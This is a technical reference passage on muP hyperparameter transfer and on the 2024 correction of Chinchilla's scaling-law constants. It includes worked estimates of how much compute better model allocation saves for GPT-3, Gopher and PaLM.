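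The output layer turns $n$ hidden values into a score for each possible next token. Training makes those hidden values line up with the output weights, so the terms in the sum stop canceling and the score would grow with width. The $1/n$ multiplier prevents this. A developer can get the same result without a multiplier by using an initial variance of $1/n^2$ and a learning rate proportional to $1/n$. (One passage in the appendix of *Tensor Programs V* has the Adam rate of the input layer growing with $n$. This contradicts the paper's own tables and looks like a slip.)

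The attention rule has a similar origin. At the start of training the two lists are unrelated, so their product grows as $\sqrt{d}$, and the standard parametrization divides it by $\sqrt{d}$. Once the model has learned to match them, the product grows as $d$.

Developers choose a base width at which muP and the standard parametrization are identical, and scale from there. To go from a base width of 256 to a width of 4,096, they divide the hidden weights' learning rate and the output scores by 16, and leave the embeddings' learning rate unchanged.

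Later work gave the rules a stronger theoretical basis. In *Tensor Programs IVb*, Yang and Littwin (2023) formally derived the wide-network limit for Adam and similar algorithms. In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) derived the rules more simply, using the spectral norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Both the weights and their updates should have a spectral norm proportional to the square root of the ratio of the layer's outputs to its inputs. For the hidden layer above, that ratio is 1 and the first Adam update has a norm of $\eta n$, so the learning rate must again shrink as $1/n$. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) gives a version that also adjusts for depth and raises weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) in proportion to width.

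The theoretical argument for reusing settings is that a muP network approaches a definite limit as it gets wider. The curve of loss against learning rate then settles into a fixed shape, with its lowest point at a fixed learning rate. The argument needs this limit because keeping updates the same size does not by itself prove that the best settings stay the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a puzzle. The small model must be wide enough for its best settings to have settled, yet its loss must still be far from the limit, or there would be no reason to train a larger model. Their experiments show that such widths exist, but they left the explanation to later research.

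### How muTransfer works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set up the large model in muP.
2. Build a proxy model with the same design but a smaller width, and sometimes fewer layers.
3. Train the proxy many times with different hyperparameters and pick the combination with the lowest loss.
4. Copy that combination to the large model, let the muP rules adjust it for width, and train once.

The proxy cannot be arbitrarily small. Yang and colleagues suggest a width of at least about 256, four layers, batches of 32 sequences, sequences of 128 tokens and 5,000 updates. The setup is easy to get wrong, so they recommend training models of several widths for a few steps and checking that their internal values change by similar amounts.

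The settings that transfer include the learning rate and its schedule, momentum (how much each update carries over from earlier ones), the spread of the initial weights, and the multipliers. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not transfer well, and in these experiments neither did weight decay. Developers use both to stop a model from memorizing its training data. How much dropout or weight decay a model needs depends on the amount of data as well as the model's size, but the muP rules account only for width. This is a minor problem for a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, but a serious one for fine-tuning on a small dataset. Yang and colleagues chose their fine-tuning settings by hand.

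The theory behind muTransfer covers only transfer across width. For depth, batch size, sequence length and training time, the evidence came from small Transformers, and there were exceptions. For example, the best spread of initial weights did not transfer well from shallow networks to deep ones. Developers who follow Chinchilla's rule train a larger model on many more tokens than its proxy, so they also rely on transfer across training time, which the theory doesn't cover.

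### Translation models and BERT

Yang and colleagues compared muTransfer directly with a full-size search on a German-to-English translation model with 40 million parameters. muTransfer searched on a proxy model a quarter as wide, with 4 million parameters. Both methods had the same compute budget, enough for 5 trials at full size or 64 on the proxy, and the researchers repeated each search 25 times. The median BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 35.33 for muTransfer and 35.00 for the full-size search. The gap was wider at the 25th percentile, with scores of 35.27 and 33.62. According to *µTransfer*, a Microsoft article by members of the team, muTransfer was about ten times as compute-efficient for tuning across all the budgets they tried.

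This is a large saving in search compute, but it did not produce a better model than other people's careful tuning had. The translation software's default settings scored 35.40 with no new search. On an English-to-German model with 211 million parameters, muTransfer's median score was 26.34, compared with 26.40 for the defaults.

The researchers ran a larger test on BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words. They tuned six hyperparameters on a proxy with 13 million parameters, trying 256 combinations for 100,000 updates each. They then copied the best combination to BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters and trains for a million updates. Each trial took about 1/220 of the compute of a full BERT-large run, so the whole search took about as much compute as 1.16 full runs.

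The baseline was a version of BERT-large with published settings that the researchers describe as well tuned. muTransfer lowered its test loss from 1.731 to 1.683. Accuracy rose from 86.3% to 87.0% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 90.9% to 91.4% on recognizing duplicate questions. Settings from the same search also lowered the loss of BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, from 1.995 to 1.970. When the researchers copied settings under the standard parametrization instead, training diverged, meaning that the loss grew uncontrollably. That comparison overstates muTransfer's advantage, since a developer who knows that larger models need lower learning rates would not copy the settings unchanged.

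By this reference's own crude estimate, the search was not worth its compute for a single BERT-large model, but it would be if the developer reused the settings on many models or on a much larger one. The estimate is based on the two baseline models. BERT-large took between 3.2 and 5.5 times as much compute as BERT-base, depending on whether one compares parameters or the speedups in the paper, and its loss was 0.264 lower. If loss kept falling at that rate, a further drop of 0.048, which is what the search gained, would take 1.2 to 1.4 times as much compute as BERT-large. The search used 116% of the compute of a training run, whereas adding 20% to 40% to the run itself might have lowered the loss as much.

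### The GPT-3 experiment

The larger model was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The team trained it on 300 billion tokens. They made the proxy by cutting the width to 256, which left about 40 million parameters.

They drew random values for six hyperparameters: the learning rate, the scale of the initial weights, two settings that control how sharply the model turns scores into probabilities, and multipliers for the token and position embeddings. The ranges were wide, with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1. They trained the proxy 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion, and 101 of the 467 runs diverged. Similar settings worked best in the shorter and longer runs. Only the learning rate and the initial scale had much effect, so the team set those to 0.006 and 2.5, raised the token-embedding multiplier to 10, and left the rest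 at their default of 1.

The first attempt to train the full model diverged repeatedly. The team traced the failures to numbers too small for the 16-bit format it was using, and switched to 32-bit numbers to finish the run. It also trained a second 6.7-billion-parameter model with the original GPT-3 settings, because OpenAI's software had changed since 2020. The table compares this re-run and the two published GPT-3 models with the muTransfer model. Lower is better in the first two rows. The other rows show accuracy, except for SQuAD, which is scored by F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer.

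| Test | muTransfer, 6.7B | Re-run, 6.7B | Published, 6.7B | Published, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.98 | 2.03 | not given | not given |
| Penn Treebank (news text, perplexity) | 11.4 | 13.0 | not given | not given |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 72.0 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 73.5 | 70.8 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| LAMBADA, several examples | 74.7 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 81.3 |
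| TriviaQA (general knowledge), no examples | 47.0 | 37.5 | 38.7 | 41.8 |
| TriviaQA, several examples | 55.5 | 49.9 | 51.6 | 57.5 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage), several examples | 68.9 | 58.4 | 62.1 | 67.7 |

The muTransfer model beat the published model of the same size on most tests and came close to the published model with 13 billion parameters. Of the 32 tests on which the paper compares it with the larger model, the muTransfer model did better on 22 when the prompt contained no examples and on 15 when the prompt contained several.

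The models also differed in more than their tuning. The muTransfer model used relative attention, which works with the distance between two tokens, while both published models used absolute positions. The re-run was supposed to use relative attention too, but the team discovered after finishing all the experiments that it had used absolute positions by mistake. The 2022 version of the paper discloses this, but the main text of the 2021 conference version does not. The re-run also used 16-bit numbers, and the team lacked the resources to repeat it with 32-bit ones.

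The learning-rate schedules also differed. The muTransfer model's rate fell in a straight line, which had worked better in tests on the proxy, so this difference can fairly count as part of the tuning. The re-run's rate followed a curve down to zero, whereas the original GPT-3's stopped at 10% of its starting value. The re-run performed slightly worse than the published GPT-3, so it is a slightly easier baseline to beat.

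### What the 7% measures

The 7% is the compute for all 467 proxy runs divided by the compute for one full run. With parameters and tokens in billions, this is

$$\frac{0.04 \times (350 \times 4 + 117 \times 16)}{6.7 \times 300} \approx 0.065$$

which Yang and colleagues round up. It is a cost on top of the training run. A developer who uses muTransfer in this way spends about 1.07 times as much compute as one who guesses the settings and trains once.

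The figure looks like a saving only when compared with a search at full size. Trying all 467 combinations on the 6.7-billion-parameter model would have taken about $5.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 18 times the compute used to train the largest GPT-3 model. The proxy search used about 1/7,000 of that compute, but no developer saved the difference, because nobody would have run the full-size search.

The share of compute that muTransfer's search takes depends on how many trials a developer runs, how long they last and how large the final model is. The BERT search took 116% of the compute of a full training run because BERT-large is small. The 467 runs behind the 7% figure would have taken 0.25% of the compute used to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, though the team did not test whether the settings would still have worked at that size.

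The count also leaves out the failed attempts at the full model and the effect of switching to 32-bit numbers. Those numbers take twice the memory and are slower to process on the chips the team used, even when the number of operations is the same.

Using muP can help a developer avoid failed runs. In a separate project, a standard 6-billion-parameter language model kept failing partway through training. Yang and colleagues converted its hyperparameters to a 100-million-parameter model, reproduced the instability there, and fixed it by retuning the small model. They do not estimate how much compute this saved.

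### How much compute was the better model worth?

Yang and colleagues do not give a compute-equivalent gain for the GPT-3 experiment, so we estimate one here from the validation losses. It measures how much more compute OpenAI's old settings would have needed to lower the loss from 2.03 to 1.98.

The Chinchilla formula gives about 5.6 billion parameters and 360 billion tokens as the best allocation for this budget. The actual model was close to that, so the conversion from the first section applies, with the ratio of reducible losses raised to the power 6.5. But DeepMind's value for E, 1.69, is for different text and a different tokenizer. With that value, the formula predicts a loss of 2.13 for the re-run, which is 0.10 too high. Lowering E to 1.59 makes the prediction match the actual loss.

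Kaplan's law for parameters, which has no constant term E and was fitted to earlier OpenAI models, gives a lower estimate. Under that law, reducing the loss by 2.5% takes 1.39 times as many parameters, and therefore 1.39 times as much compute for the same number of tokens.

| Assumption | Gain | Gain after paying for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula, E = 1.69 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Chinchilla formula, E = 1.59 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
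| Kaplan's law for parameters | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The middle row is the most plausible, because its formula fits the baseline and, unlike Kaplan's law, includes E. But the paper gives the losses to only two decimal places, and rounding alone could put the gain anywhere from 1.9 to 2.6. The 13-billion-parameter model suggests a similar gain, since it used 1.9 times as much compute and did about equally well when the prompt contained several examples.

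A factor of about 2 would put muP in the same range as the published estimates for Chinchilla, but it is probably too high for the effect of tuning because it includes whatever relative attention and 32-bit numbers contributed. No experiment in the paper separates their effects from that of the hyperparameters.

Even the part of the improvement that came from tuning depends on the baseline. OpenAI might have gotten much of it without muP by searching for a better initial scale or embedding multiplier on a small standard model, then lowering the learning rate for the large one by a rule of thumb. The translation experiments suggest this, since muTransfer only matched settings there that others had already tuned well. From 2023 onward, researchers began testing muP against baselines tuned just as carefully.

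## 2024: The dispute over Chinchilla's fitted coefficients

Researchers mostly convert a better loss into saved compute with the Chinchilla formula, $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, so their estimates depend on the five constants DeepMind fitted. In April 2024, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Josh You of Epoch AI reported in *Chinchilla Scaling* that those constants were wrong. By the time they revised the paper in May, a lead author of the Chinchilla paper had explained the main cause.

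The constants come from the third of DeepMind's three methods. People used its formula widely because it predicts the loss for any combination of parameters and tokens, including bad ones, whereas the other two methods only give the best allocation for a budget. Epoch's summary of *Chinchilla Scaling* lists work that relied on the published constants, including a study of how to trade training compute against the compute for running a model, an estimate of the carbon footprint of training, a well-known blog post about running out of text, and several of Epoch's own forecasts.

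### Recovering the data from a figure

The Chinchilla paper shows its training runs as colored dots on a chart. A dot's position gives the model's size and training compute, and its color gives the final loss. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the PDF to a format that lists the exact coordinates and color of every dot, then matched the colors against the chart's color scale. This gave them data on 245 of the more than 400 runs. They left out five with unusually high losses and fitted the formula to the other 240.

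The color scale has only 256 shades for losses between 2 and 5, so each recovered loss is accurate to about 0.01. The model sizes are also slightly uncertain because their axis has no tick marks, so the team had to assume that each label was centered on its value.

The researchers followed DeepMind's fitting procedure. They ran an optimizer, a program that adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the mismatch between predicted and observed losses, from 4,500 different combinations of starting values and kept the best result. The table compares their constants with DeepMind's, which are printed to two decimal places in the Chinchilla paper but appear with more digits in the PDF's source file. The lower rows are calculated from the constants using the method in the first section.

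| | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, all 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 1.89 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 | 463.3 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 12,530 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.345 |
| $\beta$ | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.452 |
| Predicted loss, 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
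| Predicted loss, Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| Reducible part of Chinchilla's loss | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Best model size for Chinchilla's compute | 32 billion | 41 billion | 73 billion | 124 billion |
| Tokens per parameter at that size | 93 | 59 | 18 | 6 |

The last three columns give the same loss for a small model well inside the range of the data, but they diverge at Chinchilla's scale, which is about 200 times the compute of the largest equal-compute experiments. The refit has a higher E and a data penalty that shrinks faster, so less of Chinchilla's loss is reducible. The exponent that converts a ratio of reducible losses into a ratio of compute also falls, from 6.5 to 5.6. Both changes affect the estimated saving.

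### A poor fit, narrow intervals and a ratio of 70

Besiroglu and colleagues had three complaints about the published constants. The first was that the constants did not fit the data. The refit came closer than the published formula to the observed loss in 90% of the runs. The published formula's predictions were too high by about 0.05 on average, which is too much to be explained by errors in reading the colors, since those are at most 0.015.

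The April version tested only the rounded constants. In May the team added the unrounded ones and compared both sets with the refit by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a formula, allowing for random error, assigns to the observed losses. The rounded constants scored 562, the unrounded ones 838 and the refit 880, where higher is better. Rounding therefore explains 276 of the 318 points between the published formula and the best fit, so the first complaint is much weaker than it looked in April. The remaining 42 points are still too many to attribute to chance. If DeepMind's unrounded constants were the true ones, a refit would beat them by that much in about one in $10^{16}$ datasets, assuming the errors of different runs are independent.

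The confidence intervals were also far too narrow. DeepMind used the third method to estimate that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.454, with an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.512 with a standard error of 0.018, which makes an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide as DeepMind's. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so DeepMind would have needed $50^2$, or 2,500, times as many runs as the 240 in the refit, which is 600,000 (nearer 500,000 without rounding the interval to 0.05). Besiroglu's team considered whether DeepMind had also counted losses recorded partway through each run, which could have supplied that many data points, but thought it unlikely because the Chinchilla paper describes using only final losses.

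Besiroglu and colleagues' last complaint was that DeepMind's constants call for about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with its first two methods. The exact number implied by the constants rises with the compute budget and is 59 at Chinchilla's. The refit gives 18 tokens per parameter at that budget and an optimal size of 73 billion parameters, close to the 70 billion that DeepMind chose.

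### Rounding and an optimizer that stopped early

Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 matters because $\beta$ is the exponent on the number of training tokens, which is very large. At $10^{11}$ tokens, $D^{0.0049}$ is 1.13, so the rounded exponent makes the data penalty 13% too large, or 0.34 instead of 0.30. For comparison, the formula predicts a difference in loss of only about 0.06 between Gopher and Chinchilla. Rounding also raises the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters at Chinchilla's budget from 59 to 93. Anyone who copied the constants from the paper's text was therefore using a worse formula than the one DeepMind had fitted.

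The optimizer, not rounding, explains the narrow intervals and why even the unrounded constants imply three times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla had. DeepMind had set it to minimize the average mismatch over all runs instead of the sum. The same constants minimize both, but an optimizer stops once its steps bring less improvement than a fixed threshold in the software. Under DeepMind's measure of mismatch, a run whose loss the formula misses by 1% contributes only about 0.00001. Averaging keeps the total that small, so the improvements soon fell below the threshold and the optimizer stopped before reaching the best constants.

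This formula is especially prone to the problem. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that, near the best fit to a simulated, noise-free dataset, the mismatch rose steeply when they changed the exponents but barely moved when they changed A or B. An optimizer can therefore get the exponents roughly right and stop with A and B still far off, because further changes reduce the mismatch very little. DeepMind worked with the logarithms of A and B, which reduces this imbalance. The published constants are still consistent with that explanation, since DeepMind's A and B are within about 1% of each other and some of the optimizer's starting points had them equal, whereas in the refit B is more than four times A.

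Early stopping would also explain the narrow intervals. Researchers usually estimate an interval by drawing many random samples from the runs, refitting the formula to each and measuring how much the constants vary. If the optimizer barely moves in some directions, the constants vary little between samples and the estimates look precise.

Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, confirmed on Twitter that the optimizer had stopped early, and Besiroglu and colleagues report that the original team attributes all three problems to the early stop. When the replicators deliberately repeated the mistake on their own data, they recovered DeepMind's constants, which is good evidence that they had read the chart correctly. The Chinchilla paper's public record lists only one version, from 29 March 2022, so readers of the original still find the old constants.

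### What survived

DeepMind's first two methods did not use the formula, so the error did not affect them, though the second has biases of its own. Chinchilla's better results than Gopher's did not depend on the formula either. With the corrected constants, the third method gives an exponent of 0.512, which agrees with the 0.50 and 0.49 from the first two. The correction therefore strengthened the case for growing parameters and tokens at about equal rates, and for the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

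Other teams had also found similar rules with their own models. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found that better text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, by Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, reports new training runs on two other datasets that closely matched Chinchilla's rule. DeepMind's mistake did not hurt developers who only followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, but those who used the formula for something else, such as estimating how much compute a bad allocation wastes, had to redo their calculations.

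The agreement is looser at the largest budgets. For runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP or more, the refit is consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Five runs that change the answer

The weakest point of the replication is that it left out five runs. All five used about $10^{19}$ FLOP and had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain the higher losses.

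They repeated the fit with all 245 runs and concluded that their main findings held. Their finding that Chinchilla's published coefficients fit the data poorly does hold, but the recommended allocation holds up much less well. Including the five excluded runs raises $\beta$ from 0.366 to 0.452 and B from about 2,100 to 12,530, with a standard error on B of 61,650. Even without those runs, the standard error on B is 1,293, more than half its value. The paper's appendix again gives 0.512 as the exponent for model size, but its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give 0.567, which means that parameters should grow faster than tokens. The appendix also gives 25.6 tokens per parameter as the best ratio, but the printed constants give that ratio only at a budget of about $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, and they give 6 at Chinchilla's budget.

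Czech and colleagues got similar numbers when they checked their fitting software on 217 of the digitized runs, all below $10^{21}$ FLOP. Depending on the fitting method, $\beta$ ranged from 0.41 to 0.46 and E from 1.83 to 1.91, and the exponent for model size was 0.56 or 0.57. With these constants, the optimal ratio at Chinchilla's budget is 6 to 8 tokens per parameter. The match with the 245-run fit suggests that their data included the outliers. Their selection also lacked the largest runs, which are the most informative about a model of Chinchilla's size.

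Leaving out a few runs that may have gone wrong is reasonable, and the 240-run constants are the better choice for models with ordinary ratios. But the third method supports the ratio of 20 only when those runs are left out, and the stronger evidence for the ratio comes from the first two methods and from other teams' experiments.

The outliers also matter for the comparison with Kaplan's rule, which calls for between 0.08 and 0.55 tokens per parameter at the budgets of GPT-3 and its successors. The five runs did badly in this same region. For a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP with 0.3 tokens per parameter, the 240-run formula predicts a loss only about 12% higher than the best allocation would give, far less than 70%. The formula understates the harm of following Kaplan's rule exactly if the high losses were a real effect of having so little text, but if the runs simply failed, their losses aren't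 evidence about that harm either way.

### Later analyses of the same data

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another problem in the original paper. The original paper lists parameter counts for 50 models, along with dimensions such as depth and width. A standard calculation from those dimensions disagrees with the listed count for every model, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Counting five blocks of weights in each attention layer instead of the usual four reproduces the listed parameter count for 44 of the 50 models.

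The researchers refitted the formula with all three sets of sizes and found no significant change in the constants. The best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter, falling by 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute with the listed sizes and by 0.6 with the standard calculation. They used Epoch's code, and their results match the fit without the five outliers, so this is a check on the parameter counts and not on the rest of the replication.

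They then distorted the sizes on purpose to see how large an error the conclusions could survive:

- Multiplying every size by the same number changed A and left the exponents almost alone. The best ratio moved up or down but stayed constant as compute grew.
- Adding the same number of parameters to every model, or subtracting it, did more damage. An extra 40 million nearly doubles the smallest model and adds only about 0.25% to the largest. Across the range they tried, from minus 40 million to plus 40 million, $\alpha$ went from 0.20 to 0.48 and E from 1.57 to 1.90, and the best ratio no longer stayed constant as compute grew.
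- Exaggerating or shrinking the differences between small and large models had a similar effect on $\alpha$ and the ratio, but E showed no clear trend.
- Random errors mostly widened the confidence intervals.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can rely on Chinchilla's recommendations. The evidence supports this for the ratio, which the actual ambiguity in model sizes barely affects. But estimates of saved compute also need E, and an ordinary mistake, such as leaving out one part of every network, could shift E by more than the whole 2024 correction did.

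E is hard to pin down even when the sizes are right. No model in the data has a loss close to E, and a higher E with smaller penalties fits the observed losses almost as well as a lower E with larger ones. *Skaling* (2026) gets around this by comparing pairs of runs in which one had at least as much of both resources as the other and reached a lower loss. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels E, so researchers can fit the remaining constants to the differences and work out E afterward. On two datasets, this reduced most of the Chinchilla formula's errors in predicting runs outside the fitted range.

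Such errors also appear in DeepMind's own data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the digitized equal-compute runs well, including the largest, when fitted to all of them. When the researchers fitted it only to the smaller runs and predicted the larger ones, the errors grew with the gap in compute.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined how much predictions can differ between equally good fits. They used 123 of the digitized Chinchilla runs and three datasets from other developers. For each dataset, they fitted the formula in the standard way, then searched for other sets of constants that matched the data at least as well. They compared the fits' predictions at up to 300 times the largest training budget in the dataset. For the Chinchilla runs, that limit is $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 50%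 more than Chinchilla used. Depending on the dataset, the most extreme fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in their predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss.

Part of this spread comes from poor optimization. The standard fits had a mismatch 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, which allows many other fits that are no worse. Mlodozeniec and Frei averaged the mismatch over the runs and kept the optimizer's default settings, which they describe as common practice. The same combination had misled DeepMind. *(Mis)Fitting*, a 2025 survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, also warns that the choice of optimizer can change a study's conclusions, and over half of the papers it covers do not fully describe their fitting procedure. A careful fit to the Chinchilla data should have a narrower range than the standard one. Mlodozeniec and Frei's algorithm can prove how wide such a range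 is, but for a formula with five constants it needs more compute than they had.

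## 2024: The estimated gain before and after the correction

In *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, johnswentworth (2023) argued that better methods were improving AI faster than larger compute budgets were. The post gave the earliest figure for Chinchilla's gain, a factor of at least 4, but johnswentworth called this "eyeballing" and gave no calculation. An Epoch researcher later checked the claim using the corrected version of DeepMind's loss formula and estimated a factor of 1.6 to 2 for the models of the day. The published estimates fell in a similar way.

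### Two versions of one appendix

In March 2024, a month before Epoch reported the errors in DeepMind's constants, Ho and colleagues published estimated gains of 1.75 times for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 times for models the size of PaLM. They stopped at PaLM because Google had probably trained it before the better rule was known, whereas OpenAI probably understood scaling better by the time it trained GPT-4. The final version, for the NeurIPS conference later that year, lowers the estimates to 1.25 and 1.6 times, though it describes the method in almost the same words. It also drops a sentence from the introduction that had put the saving at 2 to 4 times for the largest current models.

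Ho and colleagues give no reason for the Chinchilla figure's fall from 4 to 1.6 in the final version. In an appendix, they explain that the paper's other results changed because they had fixed errors in their collection of test results and changed how they combined their statistical models. Neither change affects the Chinchilla figure, which depends only on Kaplan's and DeepMind's formulas. The obvious candidate is the corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling*, which two members of the team, Besiroglu and Erdil, had published in the meantime. Those constants produce a fall of about the right size.

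### The calculation for GPT-3

The calculations from here on are this reference's own. They use the loss formula to estimate a real model's loss from its size and amount of training text, then find how much compute the best allocation would need to reach the same loss.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens, which took $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. With the constants from the 240-run refit, its two penalties are

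$$\frac{482.01}{(1.75 \times 10^{11})^{0.3478}} = 0.0593, \qquad \frac{2085.43}{(3 \times 10^{11})^{0.3658}} = 0.1321$$

The reducible loss is their sum, 0.1913. More than two thirds of it comes from the shortage of text.

On the best allocation, the parameter penalty makes up a share $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ of the reducible loss, or 51%, and the data penalty makes up the rest. This follows from the condition in the first section that $\alpha A/N^{\alpha}$ equals $\beta B/D^{\beta}$. A well-allocated model with GPT-3's loss would therefore have penalties of 0.0981 and 0.0933. Working backward from each penalty gives the model's size and its training text:

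$$N = \left(\frac{482.01}{0.0981}\right)^{1/0.3478} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{10}, \qquad D = \left(\frac{2085.43}{0.0933}\right)^{1/0.3658} \approx 7.8 \times 10^{11}$$

That is 41 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, or $1.92 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. OpenAI used 3.15/1.92, or 1.64 times as much.

The table repeats the calculation for four models with each set of constants.

| Model | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, all 245 runs |
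|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Gopher | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| PaLM | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The correction roughly halves every figure. Rounding alone accounts for a good part of the drop. The Epoch researcher's range of 1.6 to 2 matches the corrected figures for GPT-3 and Gopher. Megatron-Turing NLG stands out because its developers trained it on the least text even though it had almost the most parameters.

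The last column shows how much the estimates depend on the five runs that *Chinchilla Scaling* left out. When the fit includes them, the estimated waste for GPT-3 and PaLM is less than a fifth of their compute. The 240-run constants remain the better choice, but the gap between the last two columns fairly reflects the formula's uncertainty at this scale.

E has no direct effect on these results, because the formula predicts the loss of both the real model and its well-allocated equivalent, and E cancels. It affects them only through the other constants, which researchers fit jointly with E. Calculations that start from a measured loss, such as the estimate for muP's GPT-3 experiment, depend on E directly.

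### What a model of the wrong size costs

A general formula shows how the gain depends on the size of the mistake. Suppose a developer with a fixed budget trains a model k times as large as the best one, and therefore on 1/k as much text. The parameter penalty shrinks by a factor of $k^{-\alpha}$ and the data penalty grows by $k^{\beta}$. Weighting each by its share of the reducible loss on the best allocation gives the factor by which the total rises:

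$$r = \frac{\beta k^{-\alpha} + \alpha k^{\beta}}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Raising r to the power $1/g$, which is 5.6 with the corrected constants, converts it into a ratio of compute. For a model twice the best size, the parameter penalty is 79% of its value at the best size and the data penalty is 129%. These changes almost cancel, so the reducible loss is only 3.1% too high. The compute ratio is therefore $1.031^{5.6}$, or about 1.19.

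| Model size relative to the best | Excess reducible loss | Compute used relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.1% | 1.06 |
| 2 times | 3.1% | 1.19 |
| 3 times | 7.8% | 1.53 |
| 4 times | 12.6% | 1.94 |
| 5 times | 17.1% | 2.4 |
| 10 times | 36% | 5.7 |

Models that are too small need nearly the same excess compute as models that are too large. The excess is 18% at half the best size and 52% at a third.

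Mistakes are cheap near the optimum because the loss is flat there: a little more of one penalty buys almost exactly as much less of the other. For moderate mistakes the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{C}{C'} \approx \exp\left[\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}(\ln k)^2\right]$$

where C is the compute used and C' the minimum for the same loss. The logarithm of the waste grows with the square of the logarithm of the mistake. (For a tenfold mistake the approximation gives 6.6 instead of 5.7, so it is better to use the full formula there.)

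Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that training a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size takes 20% more compute. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives 10% and 25% at the two ends of that range. The two teams therefore broadly agreed on how much extra compute a wrong model size requires, although they disagreed on which size was best.

DeepMind (2022) reported that a model four times smaller, trained on four times as much data, would have been better for Gopher's compute budget. A model four times too large takes 1.94 times as much training compute as necessary, so the result does not imply a fourfold saving.

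### Why the corrected constants give a smaller gain

The simplified formula depends on the constants only through $\alpha+\beta$ and k. The correction raised $\alpha+\beta$ from 0.62 to 0.71, which means a given misallocation wastes more compute. The correction still lowered the estimated gain, because it moved the best allocation closer to the one developers had been using.

With the rounded constants, the best model for GPT-3's budget has 25 billion parameters, so GPT-3 was about 7 times too large. The unrounded constants give 31 billion. The 240-run refit gives 53 billion, so by that estimate GPT-3 was 3.3 times too large. If GPT-3 had been 7 times too large, the refit's steeper exponents would have given a gain of 3.6, more than the original 3.0.

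The estimated gain therefore depends heavily on the best ratio of tokens to parameters, which is about 19 at GPT-3's budget in the refit. With the same exponents, a ratio of 10 would lower GPT-3's gain to 1.3, and a ratio of 40 would raise it to 2.3. DeepMind's other two methods also give a ratio of about 20, which makes a gain of about 1.6 for GPT-3 more believable than the formula alone would. But that estimate could easily be off by a third in either direction.

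### Can losses from two different formulas be matched?

Ho and colleagues describe a different procedure from the one above. They say they found the lowest loss possible under Kaplan's formula at each compute budget, then calculated how much compute it would take to reach that loss under the Chinchilla formula. This procedure does not work if taken literally and used with the constants Kaplan and colleagues published.

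Kaplan's formula for loss as a function of parameters and data predicts a best loss of 1.66 at GPT-3's budget. The Chinchilla formula, with the rounded constants, predicts 1.95 for its best allocation at the same budget, and its predicted loss cannot fall below 1.69 at any budget. Comparing these predictions directly would imply that Kaplan's older allocation is better and that a developer using the Chinchilla allocation could not reach 1.66 with any amount of compute.

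The reason is that the two formulas describe different things. OpenAI and DeepMind measured loss on different text, cut up by different tokenizers, and a loss per token in one setting means little in the other. The formulas also have different shapes, since only DeepMind's has a constant. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a blog post from about two months after the Chinchilla paper, compares the two and writes Kaplan's law for compute as

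$$L = \frac{26.387}{10^{0.05c}}$$

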